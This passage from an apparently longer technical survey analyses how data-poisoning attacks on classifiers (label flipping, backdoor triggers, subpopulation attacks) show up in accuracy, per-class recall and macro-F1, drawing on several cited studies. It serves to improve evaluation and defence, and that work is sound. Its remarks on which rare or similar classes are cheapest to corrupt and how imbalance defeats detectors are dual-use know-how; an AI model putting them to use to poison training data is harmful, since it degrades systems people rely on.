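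For a cluster of average size, with 1% of the images, target damage of 61.6 points lowers overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. Collateral damage of 1.3 points on the other 99% lowers it by another 1.3 points, so about two thirds of the fall comes from images the attackers were trying to leave alone. Errors within the cluster can lower accuracy by at most one point, but that ceiling doesn't limit the total fall, which is nearly two points here.

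Jagielski and colleagues note that attacking larger clusters could noticeably affect overall accuracy. Very small clusters would limit the damage. With 400 clusters, some had no members in the test set, so accuracy on that set cannot be used to measure an attack's effect on them.

### Rare classes are easier to attack

A rare class has a small weight in accuracy, and it also takes few label changes to corrupt. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (2021), a study of label flipping, likewise concludes that targeting minority groups is more efficient.

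Jagielski and colleagues prove a related result for two-class learners that make a separate decision for each subpopulation. With high probability, an attacker can make such a learner fail on the smallest subpopulation using fewer than 2*wn* poisoned points, where *w* is that group's share of the population and *n* is the size of the training set. Roughly, the attacker adds enough false labels to outnumber the true ones in that group, and a small group has few true ones. Real networks may not decide group by group. In the experiments, no subpopulation dropped to 0% accuracy even when the attackers added twice as many poisoned points as it had members.

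The evidence on backdoors comes mainly from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), whose peer-reviewed paper *RPP* covers detecting poisoned examples in imbalanced data. They define the imbalance ratio as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. To create imbalance in MNIST, they reduced the number of training examples for nine digits and kept all the 0s. The attacker then added a trigger to some images of the rare digits and relabelled them as 0.

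One comparison used training sets with 0.3% of the examples poisoned at every imbalance ratio. BadNets, an early backdoor attack that stamps a small pattern on the image, succeeded on 13.8% of the triggered test images with balanced data, 14.5% at a ratio of 10 and 21.8% at a ratio of 200. The other eight attacks also became more successful. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%, and the smallest increase was about six points.

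These low success rates come from a test in which Lin and colleagues restricted the attacks to very small triggers. They take the results as evidence that such faint triggers generally don't work well. With larger triggers, they report success above 95% on MNIST at the same poisoning rate and extreme imbalance. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded on nearly every triggered image at every imbalance ratio, including balanced data, so imbalance could not raise the success rate further. A difference appeared only when they added random noise to the triggered images. At the strongest noise level, success fell to 68.3% with balanced training data but only to 93.1% at a ratio of 200.

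The same poisoning rate also affects different shares of the attacked digits in the two MNIST training sets. The balanced set has 60,000 images, so 0.3% is 180 images, or about one in 300 of the digits from 1 to 9. At a ratio of 200, each rare digit has only about 30 images, and 0.3% of the whole set is roughly 18 images, or about 7% of the rare-digit images. The attacker achieves more with a tenth as many poisoned images, but changes a much larger share of the classes under attack.

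Lin and colleagues attribute the higher success to a bias toward the common class. Such a bias would help the attacker, but it also complicates the measurement, because a model trained on thousands of 0s and 30 examples of each other digit may classify some unfamiliar images as 0 without any trigger. To isolate the backdoor's effect, an evaluator would have to subtract the rate at which the model classifies the same images as 0 without the trigger.

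The rare class can also be the attacker's target. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) examines datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones, where class sizes decline from one to the other. Poisoned images labeled as a rare class can outnumber the real images in that class. For example, adding 180 poisoned images to a class with 30 real ones would make 86% of the class poisoned.

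Imbalance also weakens many defenses. One common method, activation clustering, looks for poisoned examples by grouping the network's internal responses to the training data. In tests by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it found 97.8% of the BadNets examples when the classes were balanced, 50.8% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and none at a ratio of 200. They explain that there are too few poisoned examples to form a clear group and too little data in rare classes for reliable statistics. Their own method checks each example separately by measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change when noise is added. It still found 83.3% of the BadNets examples at a ratio of 200, but only about 42% of those from an attack designed to be harder to detect.

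## Why accuracy understates damage between classes that look alike

An attack can leave accuracy nearly unchanged even when the source class isn't rare, if that class resembles the target class. In the running example, the recall of C rises as the recall of D falls, so accuracy drops by only half as much as it would from the damage to D alone.

Attacks between similar classes reduce accuracy only slightly, for two reasons. The clean model already misclassifies many members of the source class, so the attacker has fewer correct predictions to change. And when the boundary between two similar classes moves, correct predictions gained in one class partly offset those lost in the other.

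### Fewer correct answers to spoil

The clean model in the running example recognizes 56 of the 80 members of D and labels the other 24 as C. If those 24 are still wrong after the attack, they don't add to the fall in accuracy. If D had been as easy to recognize as A, with a clean recall of 98%, the clean model would have got about 78 members of D right. An attack that left only 8 of them right would then have removed 70 correct answers instead of 48, lowering accuracy by 7.0 points instead of 4.8, even though the poisoned model is equally bad at recognizing D in both cases.

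Recall has the same property. It would fall by about 88 points from the higher starting point, and it falls by 60 from the lower one. An evaluator can address this by reporting the poisoned model's recall alongside the change. A more serious problem for accuracy is that when one class gains correct answers and another loses them, the changes cancel out in the total over all classes.

### One class loses and the other gains

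Changing training labels from D to C moves the boundary between the two classes, so the model assigns "C" to more of the inputs near it. The model now gets some members of D wrong and some members of C right that it previously misclassified. In the running example, D loses 48 correct answers. C gains 24, because the clean model labelled 30 members of C as D and the poisoned model labels only 6 as D. Accuracy falls by the net loss of 24 correct answers out of 1,000.

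C could have gained at most 30 correct answers, because the clean model had assigned 30 members of C to D. If the clean model had never confused the two classes, C could not have gained any, and accuracy would have reflected the whole loss in D.

### Two bell curves

A simple model shows how large this exchange can be. Suppose each input is a single number. The numbers for class L (left) follow a bell curve with mean −*m* and variance 1, and those for class R (right) follow one with mean +*m*. The classes are equally common. The classifier answers "L" below a threshold *h* and "R" above it. With Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*:

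recall of L = Φ(*m* + *h*)

recall of R = Φ(*m* − *h*)

accuracy = ½ [Φ(*m* + *h*) + Φ(*m* − *h*)]

By symmetry, the best threshold is *h* = 0. An attacker who relabels training examples of R as L pushes the threshold to the right. Let φ(*z*) be the height of the bell curve at *z*. As the threshold moves, the recall of L rises at the rate φ(*m* + *h*), the recall of R falls at the rate φ(*m* − *h*), and accuracy changes at the rate

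½ [φ(*m* + *h*) − φ(*m* − *h*)]

At *h* = 0 the two heights are equal, so the slope of accuracy is zero. An input exactly on the best boundary is equally likely to belong to either class, so changing its predicted label leaves accuracy unchanged on average. Both recalls, however, already change at the rate φ(*m*) at *h* = 0.

For a small shift, R loses about φ(*m*) × *h* of its recall, while accuracy falls by about ½ × *m* × φ(*m*) × *h*². The drop in accuracy is therefore about ½ × *m* × *h* times the drop in recall. Halving the distance between the classes halves this ratio for the same shift.

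The table gives exact values for a threshold that moves from 0 to 0.5:

| Class means | Clean recall, both classes | Recall lost by R | Recall gained by L | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 59.9% | 19.7 points | 17.5 points | 1.1 points |
| ±0.5 | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 15.0 points | 2.1 points |
| ±1 | 84.1% | 15.0 points | 9.2 points | 2.9 points |
| ±2 | 97.7% | 4.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
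| ±3 | 99.9% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

With means at −0.5 and +0.5, the recall of R drops by 19.1 points, from 69.1% to 50.0%, while accuracy drops by only 2.1 points. With means at −2 and +2, the same move lowers recall by 4.4 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The accuracy losses in these two rows are fairly close, but the recall loss is more than four times as large when the means are closer together.

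Ranking the pairs by lost accuracy also puts them in the wrong order for damage to R. Accuracy falls most for the pair at ±1, although R loses more recall in both closer pairs. The pair at ±0.25 appears safer than the pair at ±2 when judged by accuracy.

The contrast is clearer when the attacker does the same damage to R in both cases. To cut R's recall by 19.1 points when the means are at ±2, the attacker has to move the threshold to about 1.2. Accuracy then falls by 8.5 points, four times as much as for the pair at ±0.5.

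Accuracy may not fall at all. Training minimizes a loss on a sample of data, so the clean threshold may be somewhat away from the best position. If the clean threshold for the pair at ±0.5 is −0.5 and the attacker moves it to +0.5, accuracy stays at 67.1%, but the recall of R falls from 84.1% to 50.0%.

When the classes differ in size, the best threshold is where the two bell curves cross after scaling each by its class's share. The slope of accuracy is zero there too, so a small shift in the threshold loses about as many correct answers in one class as it gains in the other. But the same number of answers is a larger share of the smaller class, so that class's recall changes more. In the running example, one answer is 1.25 points of recall for D, which has 80 members, and 0.83 points for C, which has 120.

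All these accuracy figures are for the pair alone. In a problem with more classes, the pair's loss counts only in proportion to its share of the test set, because accuracy is a weighted average of recalls. Suppose there are 100 classes with 100 test images each, and one pair behaves like the bell curves at ±0.5. The source class loses 19 correct answers, the target class gains 15, and accuracy falls by 4 images in 10,000. Retraining the same network with a different random seed could easily change as many predictions.

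### Similar and dissimilar pairs in federated learning

The bell curves show what happens when the boundary shifts, but not whether real attacks shift it this way. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) provides some early evidence. Tolpegin and colleagues chose the source and target classes for their label flipping by counting how often the clean model confused them. On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, they picked one pair the model confused very often, one it confused very rarely, and one in between.

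Both test sets have 1,000 images per class, so the counts convert directly into pair confusion rates. The recall changes below are averages over ten runs, apparently with the default 10% of participants malicious. The last two columns are calculated from the recall changes and leave out the eight uninvolved classes, which hardly changed.

| Source → target | Clean confusion rate | Source recall | Target recall | Share of loss offset | Change in accuracy |
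|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 1.6% | −6.28 | +1.58 | 25% | −0.47 |
| Automobile → truck | 5.6% | −6.22 | +2.28 | 37% | −0.39 |
| Dog → cat | 20.0% | −6.12 | +3.00 | 49% | −0.31 |
| Trouser → dress | 1.8% | −2.23 | +0.25 | 11% | −0.20 |
| Coat → shirt | 5.1% | −9.96 | +2.40 | 24% | −0.76 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 11.8% | −8.87 | +2.59 | 29% | −0.63 |

The three CIFAR-10 pairs are unusually easy to compare because their source classes lost almost the same amount of recall. Recall for cats rose by about half as much as recall for dogs fell, while recall for birds rose by only a quarter as much as recall for airplanes fell. The attack on dogs therefore reduced accuracy by a third less than the attack on airplanes did. On Fashion-MNIST, the source classes lost very different amounts of recall, but the offset again grew with the clean confusion rate.

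The averages cover only six pairs and are less stable than one might assume from their two decimal places. In another table in the same paper, the recall loss for airplanes with 10% of the participants malicious is 10.2 points, not 6.28. In the bell-curve model, the target class should gain back nearly all of the loss after a small shift from the best threshold. The offsets here are smaller, so wrong labels probably do some damage besides moving a boundary.

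Tolpegin and colleagues asked whether a pair of classes is easier to attack when the clean model already confuses them. They thought the attack from dog to cat might do the most harm. By their count, it caused the largest recall loss in two of six settings. The attack from airplane to bird caused the largest loss in the other four, even though that pair had the lowest clean confusion rate. They concluded that attacks are not necessarily more effective on pairs that the clean model confuses more often.

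Part of that result comes from the dog class's lower clean recall. With 40% or more of the participants malicious, dogs lost all 69.2 points of their recall. Airplanes lost 73.0 points at 40%, but they started at roughly 82%, so the poisoned model still recognized some of them. As a share of clean recall, dogs lost more. But classes that the clean model confused more often did not always lose more recall. With 30% of the participants malicious, automobiles lost 36.3 points and airplanes 48.3, although the clean model confused automobiles with trucks more often than airplanes with birds.

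### Separability and clean error

Research on linear classifiers gives a better idea of which pairs of classes are easy to attack. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the strongest known attacks on several two-class datasets. Each attack added poisoned points amounting to 3% of the clean training set and tried to raise the total error as much as possible. The researchers called an attack effective if the error rose by more than that 3%.

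The datasets include pairs of MNIST digits, photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), spam and legitimate emails (Enron), and census records that the model sorts by income (Adult). For a linear SVM, the best attack on each gave these results:

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error | Separability ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 |
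| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 |

The increase of about 9 points that the main text gives for Dogfish is the least certain. The dataset is small, and the attackers could see the test data when they designed their poisoned points. At 3% poisoning, the error was 31.8% on the test data and only 6.5% on the clean training data, so Suya and colleagues considered both.

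Separability in the last column is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For the bell curves above, the ratio of separability to spread is 2*m*. Suya and colleagues analyze the same kind of bell curves, and their formula for the error after a threshold shift is one minus the accuracy formula given earlier. They also identify a worse outcome: if the attacker can add sufficiently extreme points, training may reverse the classifier's direction, so that it labels points on the right "L" and points on the left "R". In this model, a larger ratio makes the classifier harder to reverse and a threshold shift less harmful. Permitting a wider range of values for the poisoned points makes the attacker stronger.

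Adult and Filtered Enron show that an evaluator cannot judge a dataset's vulnerability from its clean error. Adult had by far the highest clean error and still resisted the attacks well. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary. This lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack then raised the error by 33.1 percentage points.

Enron's scores aren't bell-shaped. Two bell curves with a ratio of 1.18 would overlap so much that even the best threshold would misclassify 28% of the points, but only 2.9% of the emails are misclassified. A classifier can evidently put nearly every point on the correct side while leaving many of them close to the boundary, where a small shift can change their predicted labels. In another experiment that supports this, Suya and colleagues replaced easy examples of 1s and 7s with repeated copies of images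 near the boundary. The clean error stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%, but the increase in error from poisoning grew from 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points.

The agreement between the ratio and the increase in error depends on using only test points that the clean model classifies correctly, as in the table. When Suya and colleagues included the misclassified points, the ratio for Adult dropped from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although Adult is robust and Enron is not. They justify excluding these points by arguing that an increase in error consists of new mistakes, which can only come from points that were classified correctly before. This is reasonable, but they needed the exclusion mainly for one of the seven datasets.

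"Robust" here also refers to the total error. An attack on Adult might add many errors in one income group while correcting almost as many in the other, since the clean error of 21.5% leaves plenty to correct. The attacks in these experiments did not aim for this, so the small increase of 3.2 points is no evidence that Adult would resist an attack that did.

Suya and colleagues mention that the increase relative to the clean error might matter more in security applications. Using that measure changes the order considerably. The attack on 6s and 9s raised the error rate tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.0%, while the attack on Adult raised it by only about 15% of its original value.

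### Measuring one pair at a time

In an appendix, Suya and colleagues extend the measurement to one-versus-rest classifiers. They compare each positive class with every other class separately, keep the smallest separability for each positive class, and report the lowest of these values. They argue against calculating one ratio for each binary subproblem, which pools all the negative classes, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest pair.

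In the running example, suppose the classifier for D gives members of D an average score of 0.5, members of C an average of −0.5, and members of A and B an average of −6, with a spread of 1 within each class. The ratio for D and C alone is 1. When the evaluator pools the negatives, the 800 members of A and B outnumber the 120 members of C and pull the average negative score down to about −5.3. Pooling also increases the spread, but the ratio still rises to about 2.8, so D looks well separated even though the scores for D and C have not changed.

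Suya and colleagues found the same problem with real images. They trained small neural networks that reached over 99% accuracy on MNIST and about 70% on CIFAR-10. With pooled negatives, the two datasets appeared about equally separable. CIFAR-10 was far less separable when they measured each pair of classes separately, as its lower accuracy would suggest.

The pairwise measure also helps explain why the full ten-digit problem is easier to poison than the pairs 1–7 and 6–9. At 3% poisoning, published attacks raised the error of a ten-class linear SVM from 7.4% to 15.4% and of logistic regression from 7.7% to 30.6%. The lowest pairwise ratios were 2.23 and 1.15, respectively, compared with more than 6 for both 1–7 and 6–9 in the SVM experiments. The two models are not directly comparable because the error figures come from different papers and the attack on the SVM had to get past a defense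 that filters suspicious points.

The measure worked less well across different neural networks. A deeper network for CIFAR-10 had a higher ratio than a small network for MNIST (6.36 against 4.58), but poisoning raised its error more (13.7 points against 9.6). Suya and colleagues therefore trust the comparison only between similar models. There is still reason to examine pairs separately, because pooling hides a close pair whichever model produces the scores.

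### Missed attacks and false alarms

In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the two kinds of error have very different consequences. Their classifier, a small quantum circuit with 24 adjustable parameters trained in simulation, separates benign network traffic from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. They relabelled some malicious training examples as benign and tested the classifier on 284 malicious and 216 benign examples.

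| Malicious labels flipped | Malicious traffic missed | False alarms | Mean accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 284 | 24 of 216 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 0 of 284 | 11 of 216 | 90.2% |
| 15% | 110 of 284 | 6 of 216 | 76.4% |

As the flipping rate rose, false alarms fell steadily, and at 15% the model missed 38.7% of the malicious traffic. Ajmal and colleagues attribute both changes to a shift toward predicting "benign". An operator who checked every alarm by hand might think the model had improved when the flipping rate rose from 5% to 10%.

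The damage did show up in accuracy at 15%. Between 10% and 15%, the model missed 110 more malicious examples and raised only 5 fewer false alarms. The target class can gain no more than it was getting wrong, and at 10% only 11 false alarms remained, so the gain on benign traffic could offset very little of the loss. Ajmal and colleagues say that a developer who monitored accuracy would notice the corruption at 15%, and they are probably right if the developer trains the model several times. A single run would be harder to interpret, because even without poisoning some of their runs ended near 92% and others near 75%. One result of 76% could therefore be due to an unlucky start.

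The experiment covers one dataset, two classes and a very small model. The table of poisoning results has no row for the unpoisoned model, so we can't calculate how many false alarms the flipping removed in total. Mean accuracy without poisoning was 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the differences from the means at 5% and 10% poisoning could easily be chance.

### Errors on ambiguous inputs

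Some mistakes between similar classes would occur without an attack, because some inputs are too ambiguous for any classifier to get them all right. In the bell-curve model with class means at ±0.5, even the best threshold misclassifies 30.9% of each class. An evaluator who attributed every confusion in the poisoned model to the attack would exaggerate its effect.

Because even a clean model confuses classes that look alike, its errors should be subtracted from the poisoned model's. In the running example, the poisoned model labels 72 of the 80 members of D as C (90%), while the clean model labels 24 of the 80 as C (30%), so the change to report is 60 percentage points. Ambiguity explains the clean model's 30% but not the increase, because both models are tested on the same inputs.

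*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* excludes groups that the clean model already misclassifies at least half the time. Rose, Suya and Evans counted an attack as successful when the poisoned model misclassified at least half of a chosen group, and they measured difficulty by the smallest number of poisoned points that achieved this. The excluded groups would need no poisoned points at all. Leaving them out avoids crediting the attacker with errors the clean model already made, but it also discards groups whose error an attack could have raised much further. A group with a clean error of 51% is excluded even if poisoning would raise its error to 100%. Reporting the change in error would allow the analysis to include such groups.

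The objection matters most for attacks on single inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often each test image received its correct label during training. They then attacked individual images, counting a success when the poisoned network gave the image the attacker's chosen label. The success rate was 93.83% for the images that clean networks classified least reliably and as low as 47.28%, with some target labels, for those they classified most reliably.

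Xu and colleagues conclude that average success rates make attacks look stronger than they are against difficult targets. Unstable images are also more likely to receive the attacker's label without any poisoning. For example, if clean networks gave an image that label in 30 of 100 runs, a success rate of 90% would be an increase of only 60 percentage points. A single clean network could not reveal that 30% rate, because it gives the image only one label.

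The objection is harder to answer if one accepts the comparison with the clean model but questions whether the new errors matter. In the bell-curve model at ±0.5, the inputs whose label changes lie between 0 and 0.5. Each has a 50% to 62% chance of belonging to R, so the clean model's answer was only slightly better than chance. Of the inputs that change from "R" to "L", 56% really belong to R and 44% to L. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, the attack has done little harm, and the small fall in accuracy measures it adequately.

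The two directions of confusion between similar classes often do different amounts of harm. In intrusion detection, a false alarm wastes an operator's time, while a missed attack can bring down a server. An attacker who moves the boundary between the classes chooses which error becomes more common. The added errors all fall on members of the source class, who don't benefit when another class gains correct answers. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whereas separate figures for the two directions would let the developer weight each error by the harm it does.

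## What macro-F1 shows and what it still hides

A ten-class problem has 90 pair confusion rates, more than most evaluators want to report. Many poisoning studies instead report a single number, macro-F1, alongside accuracy. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, however many test points the class has, so it shows damage to a rare class much more clearly than accuracy does.

### The F1 score of one class

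F1 combines the precision and recall of a class. For a given class, let TP (true positives) be the number of its test points that the model labels correctly, and FN (false negatives) the number that the model assigns to other classes. Let FP (false positives) be the number of points from other classes that the model assigns to this one. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A class with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%, although the ordinary mean is 55%.

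The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, the points from other classes that the model correctly keeps out of the class being scored. F1 therefore avoids the inflated scores that binary accuracy gives in one-versus-rest subproblems. In the running example, the F1 of D falls from 0.675 to 0.170, and a classifier that always predicted "not D" would have an F1 of zero.

### Macro-F1 in the running example

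Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the class scores. With *K* classes:

macro-F1 = (1/*K*) × Σ F1(*i*)

The counts for the running example come directly from the two confusion matrices:

| Class | Clean TP, FP, FN | Clean F1 | Poisoned TP, FP, FN | Poisoned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490, 12, 10 | 0.978 | 490, 12, 10 | 0.978 |
| B | 288, 10, 12 | 0.963 | 288, 10, 12 | 0.963 |
| C | 90, 24, 30 | 0.769 | 114, 72, 6 | 0.745 |
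| D | 56, 30, 24 | 0.675 | 8, 6, 72 | 0.170 |
| Mean | | 0.846 | | 0.714 |

On a 100-point scale, macro-F1 falls by 13.2 points, while accuracy falls by 2.4. Class D accounts for 12.6 of the 13.2 points because it has a quarter of the weight in macro-F1, although it makes up only 8% of the test set.

Class C accounts for the rest. Its recall rises from 75% to 95%, but its score falls because the model labels 48 more members of D as C, which lowers C's precision from 79% to 61%. Each of those mistakes is a false negative for D and a false positive for C, so it lowers the scores of both classes. The changes in row C affect accuracy only by adding 24 correct answers.

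### Other averages

Evaluators can combine the same counts in several other ways, and the names are easy to mix up.

Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes, then applies the F1 formula once. Each mistake adds one false positive and one false negative to the totals, so with *T* correct answers and *E* errors, micro-F1 is 2*T*/(2*T* + 2*E*). This equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information.

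Weighted F1 averages the per-class F1 scores in proportion to the number of test points in each class. Like accuracy, it therefore falls only slightly when an attack damages a rare class.

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the per-class recalls. It equals the accuracy the model would have if every class were equally common in the test set and the recalls stayed the same. In the running example, D loses 60 points of recall and C gains 20, so balanced accuracy falls by (60 − 20)/4 = 10 points.

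| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro-F1 | 0.924 | 0.900 | 2.4 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.924 | 0.881 | 4.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.848 | 0.748 | 10.0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.846 | 0.714 | 13.2 |

Macro-F1 depends on the mix of classes in the test set because precision does, while balanced accuracy does not. If the same two models were tested on 250 examples from each class, balanced accuracy would still fall by 10 points, but macro-F1 would fall by 15.2 points instead of 13.2. Two studies can therefore report different macro-F1 values for the same model if their test sets have different class proportions.

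Equal weights also make both measures noisier. Suppose one of four classes has ten of the 1,000 test points. One changed prediction in that class moves accuracy by 0.1 points and balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, so a 2.5-point drop in balanced accuracy could easily be chance.

### Two formulas called macro-F1

Some researchers calculate macro-F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, warn that this gives different numbers from the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

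In the running example, the two formulas nearly agree for the clean model, at 0.846 and 0.847. For the poisoned model, mean precision is 0.782 and mean recall is 0.748, so the second formula gives 0.764, while the first gives 0.714. The attack therefore lowers macro-F1 by 13.2 points under the first formula and 8.2 under the second.

The second formula never gives the lower value, because the harmonic mean is a concave function of precision and recall. The two values diverge when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. An attack that moves members of a source class into a target class tends to produce this pattern, because the source class loses recall and the target class loses precision. In an extreme case, half the classes have precision near 1 and recall near 0, and the other half have the opposite. Every class's F1 is then close to 0, but the second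 formula gives about 0.5.

An evaluator comparing a clean model with a poisoned one therefore needs to use the same formula for both and state which one. The rest of this section uses the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

### One class among many

Each class has a weight of 1/*K* in macro-F1, and that weight shrinks as the number of classes grows. Suppose a clean model recognizes every member of *K* equally large classes, and a poisoned one assigns all members of one class to another. The F1 of the source class falls from 1 to 0. The target class still has perfect recall, but half the points with its label are wrong, so its F1 falls to 0.667. The class scores lose 1.33 in total, and macro-F1 falls by 1.33/*K*:

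| Number of classes | Fall in accuracy | Fall in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 33.3 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 13.3 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 1.3 points |

With a hundred classes, macro-F1 falls only from 1.000 to 0.987 even though the model misclassifies every example of the source class. The drop can be somewhat larger if the source class is much bigger than the target class, because the false positives then far outnumber the target's true positives. But as long as the attack affects only two classes, macro-F1 cannot fall by more than 2/*K*, which is 0.02 for a hundred classes.

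Macro-F1 has a clear advantage over accuracy only for classes that make up less than 1/*K* of the test set, where *K* is the number of classes. When classes are equal in size, balanced accuracy (the mean of per-class recall) equals accuracy. CIFAR-10's test classes are equal in size, so when Tolpegin and colleagues poisoned a model until it recognized no dogs, balanced accuracy must have fallen by the same 3.9 points as accuracy. An evaluator can keep the mean from hiding such a failure by also reporting the largest fall in any class's F1 or recall.

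### Classes that look alike

Macro-F1 is little better than accuracy at revealing a drop in one class's recall when two equally common classes overlap. In the bell-curve model with class means at −0.5 and +0.5, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 lowers the recall of the right-hand class, R, by 19.1 points, but lowers accuracy by only 2.1 points and macro-F1 by only 3.1.

Even the F1 of class R falls by only 8.9 points, from 0.691 to 0.603. The model now assigns fewer data points to R, and a larger share of them belong there, so R's precision rises from 69.1% to 75.9% and makes up for part of the lost recall. The F1 of the left-hand class rises by 2.7 points, which offsets part of R's loss in the mean. If these two classes were in a hundred-class problem and the other 98 did not change, macro-F1 would fall by 0.06 points.

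Macro-F1, like accuracy, stays exactly the same when the attacker moves the threshold from −0.5 to +0.5. The poisoned model is a mirror image of the clean one, so the two classes swap their precision, recall and F1. Macro-F1 is 0.661 before and after the attack, although R loses 34 points of recall.

### The same score for different errors

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the sum of the class's row and column totals in the confusion matrix. The score therefore depends only on the diagonal cell, the row total and the column total. Two models can have the same values of these for every class and still make different mistakes.

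Here is another possible result of poisoning the classifier in the running example:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| B | 0 | 288 | 12 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| D | 12 | 10 | 50 | 8 | 80 |

The diagonal and all the totals are the same as for the original poisoned model, so accuracy is still 90.0%, macro-F1 is still 0.714, and every class has the same precision, recall and F1. None of these scores reveals that this model labels 50 of the 80 members of D as C, while the original labels 72 of them as C. The attacker cares about the pair confusion rate from D to C, which is 62.5% for this model and 90% for the original.

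### Random flips on balanced data

Khan and Abusaqer provide a multi-class test in which accuracy and macro-F1 agree almost perfectly. Besides MNIST, they flipped labels at random in Fashion-MNIST, which also has ten classes, and they tested a linear SVM and poisoning rates of 5% and 10% as well. Their samples preserved the class proportions. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the losses were:

| Dataset | Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in macro-F1 |
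|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.0705 | 0.0716 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 0.0495 | 0.0492 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.0075 | 0.0077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.0500 | 0.0494 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 0.0600 | 0.0616 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |

In all 18 combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate, the losses in accuracy and macro-F1 differ by at most 0.2 points. Such a small gap is expected when the classes are about equally common and the flips favor none of them. If the model also predicts each class about as often as it occurs, each class has roughly equal precision and recall, so its F1 is close to its recall. Macro-F1 is then close to the mean recall, which is about the same as accuracy.

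The similar falls in accuracy and macro-F1 don't justify Khan and Abusaqer's inference that the false labels did broad damage rather than affecting only a few classes. The accuracy loss of 0.0705 is 141 correct answers out of 2,000. All of it could have come from two digits, if about 70 more 4s were classified as 9s and about 70 more 9s as 4s. The number of predictions for each digit would hardly change, and macro-F1 would fall by almost the same amount as accuracy, although the other eight digits would be unaffected. The damage was probably broad, because the researchers chose the labels at random, but confirming this would require the recall for each digit.

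They also calculated macro-F1 for their backdoored models on the ordinary test images. It fell by less than one point in most cases and never by more than 3.2, while the models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of the images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

### Unequal classes

The two measures should differ more when class sizes are unequal. In *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) studied six learning algorithms on three datasets: Iris (a small set of flower measurements in three classes), MNIST (ten classes) and ISIC (603 skin-lesion records in four classes). Their attack relabels the training points that lie farthest from the boundaries between classes.

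In ISIC, the largest class makes up about 76% of the data, and the others about 14%, 5% and 2%. A classifier that always predicted the largest class would have an accuracy of about 76% but a macro-F1 of only 0.22. One of the procedures, *k*-nearest neighbours, labels each point by a vote among the *k* most similar training points. With *k* = 5, its accuracy was 82.1% on clean data and 74.1% after the attack had relabelled 25% of the data. An accuracy of 74.1% could come from a model that recognizes no rare lesions, or from one that still recognizes many of them but makes more mistakes on the common class. Macro-F1 would be much lower in the first case.

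Paracha and colleagues plotted F1, but their curves are hard to compare with results from other studies because their formulas for precision and recall show no average over the classes. They also report that the precision of a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier dropped to zero or below on Iris at 15% poisoning. Precision cannot be negative, and its mean over the classes is zero only if every prediction is wrong, which the accuracy figures rule out. Perhaps the value is for a single class.

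They conclude that imbalance can make poisoning worse and that models lose less accuracy when there are more classes. Decision trees, for example, lost 31.6 points on Iris, 17.9 on ISIC and 15.2 on MNIST at 25% poisoning. These results are consistent with the second conclusion, but three datasets cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes. MNIST also has more than a hundred times as many examples as either of the other two and far more features.

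The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025), adds a defence. The defended models keep accuracy above 90% under three poisoning attacks, but recall and F1 only above 75%, though for naive Bayes on MNIST they fall as low as 57% and 56% respectively.

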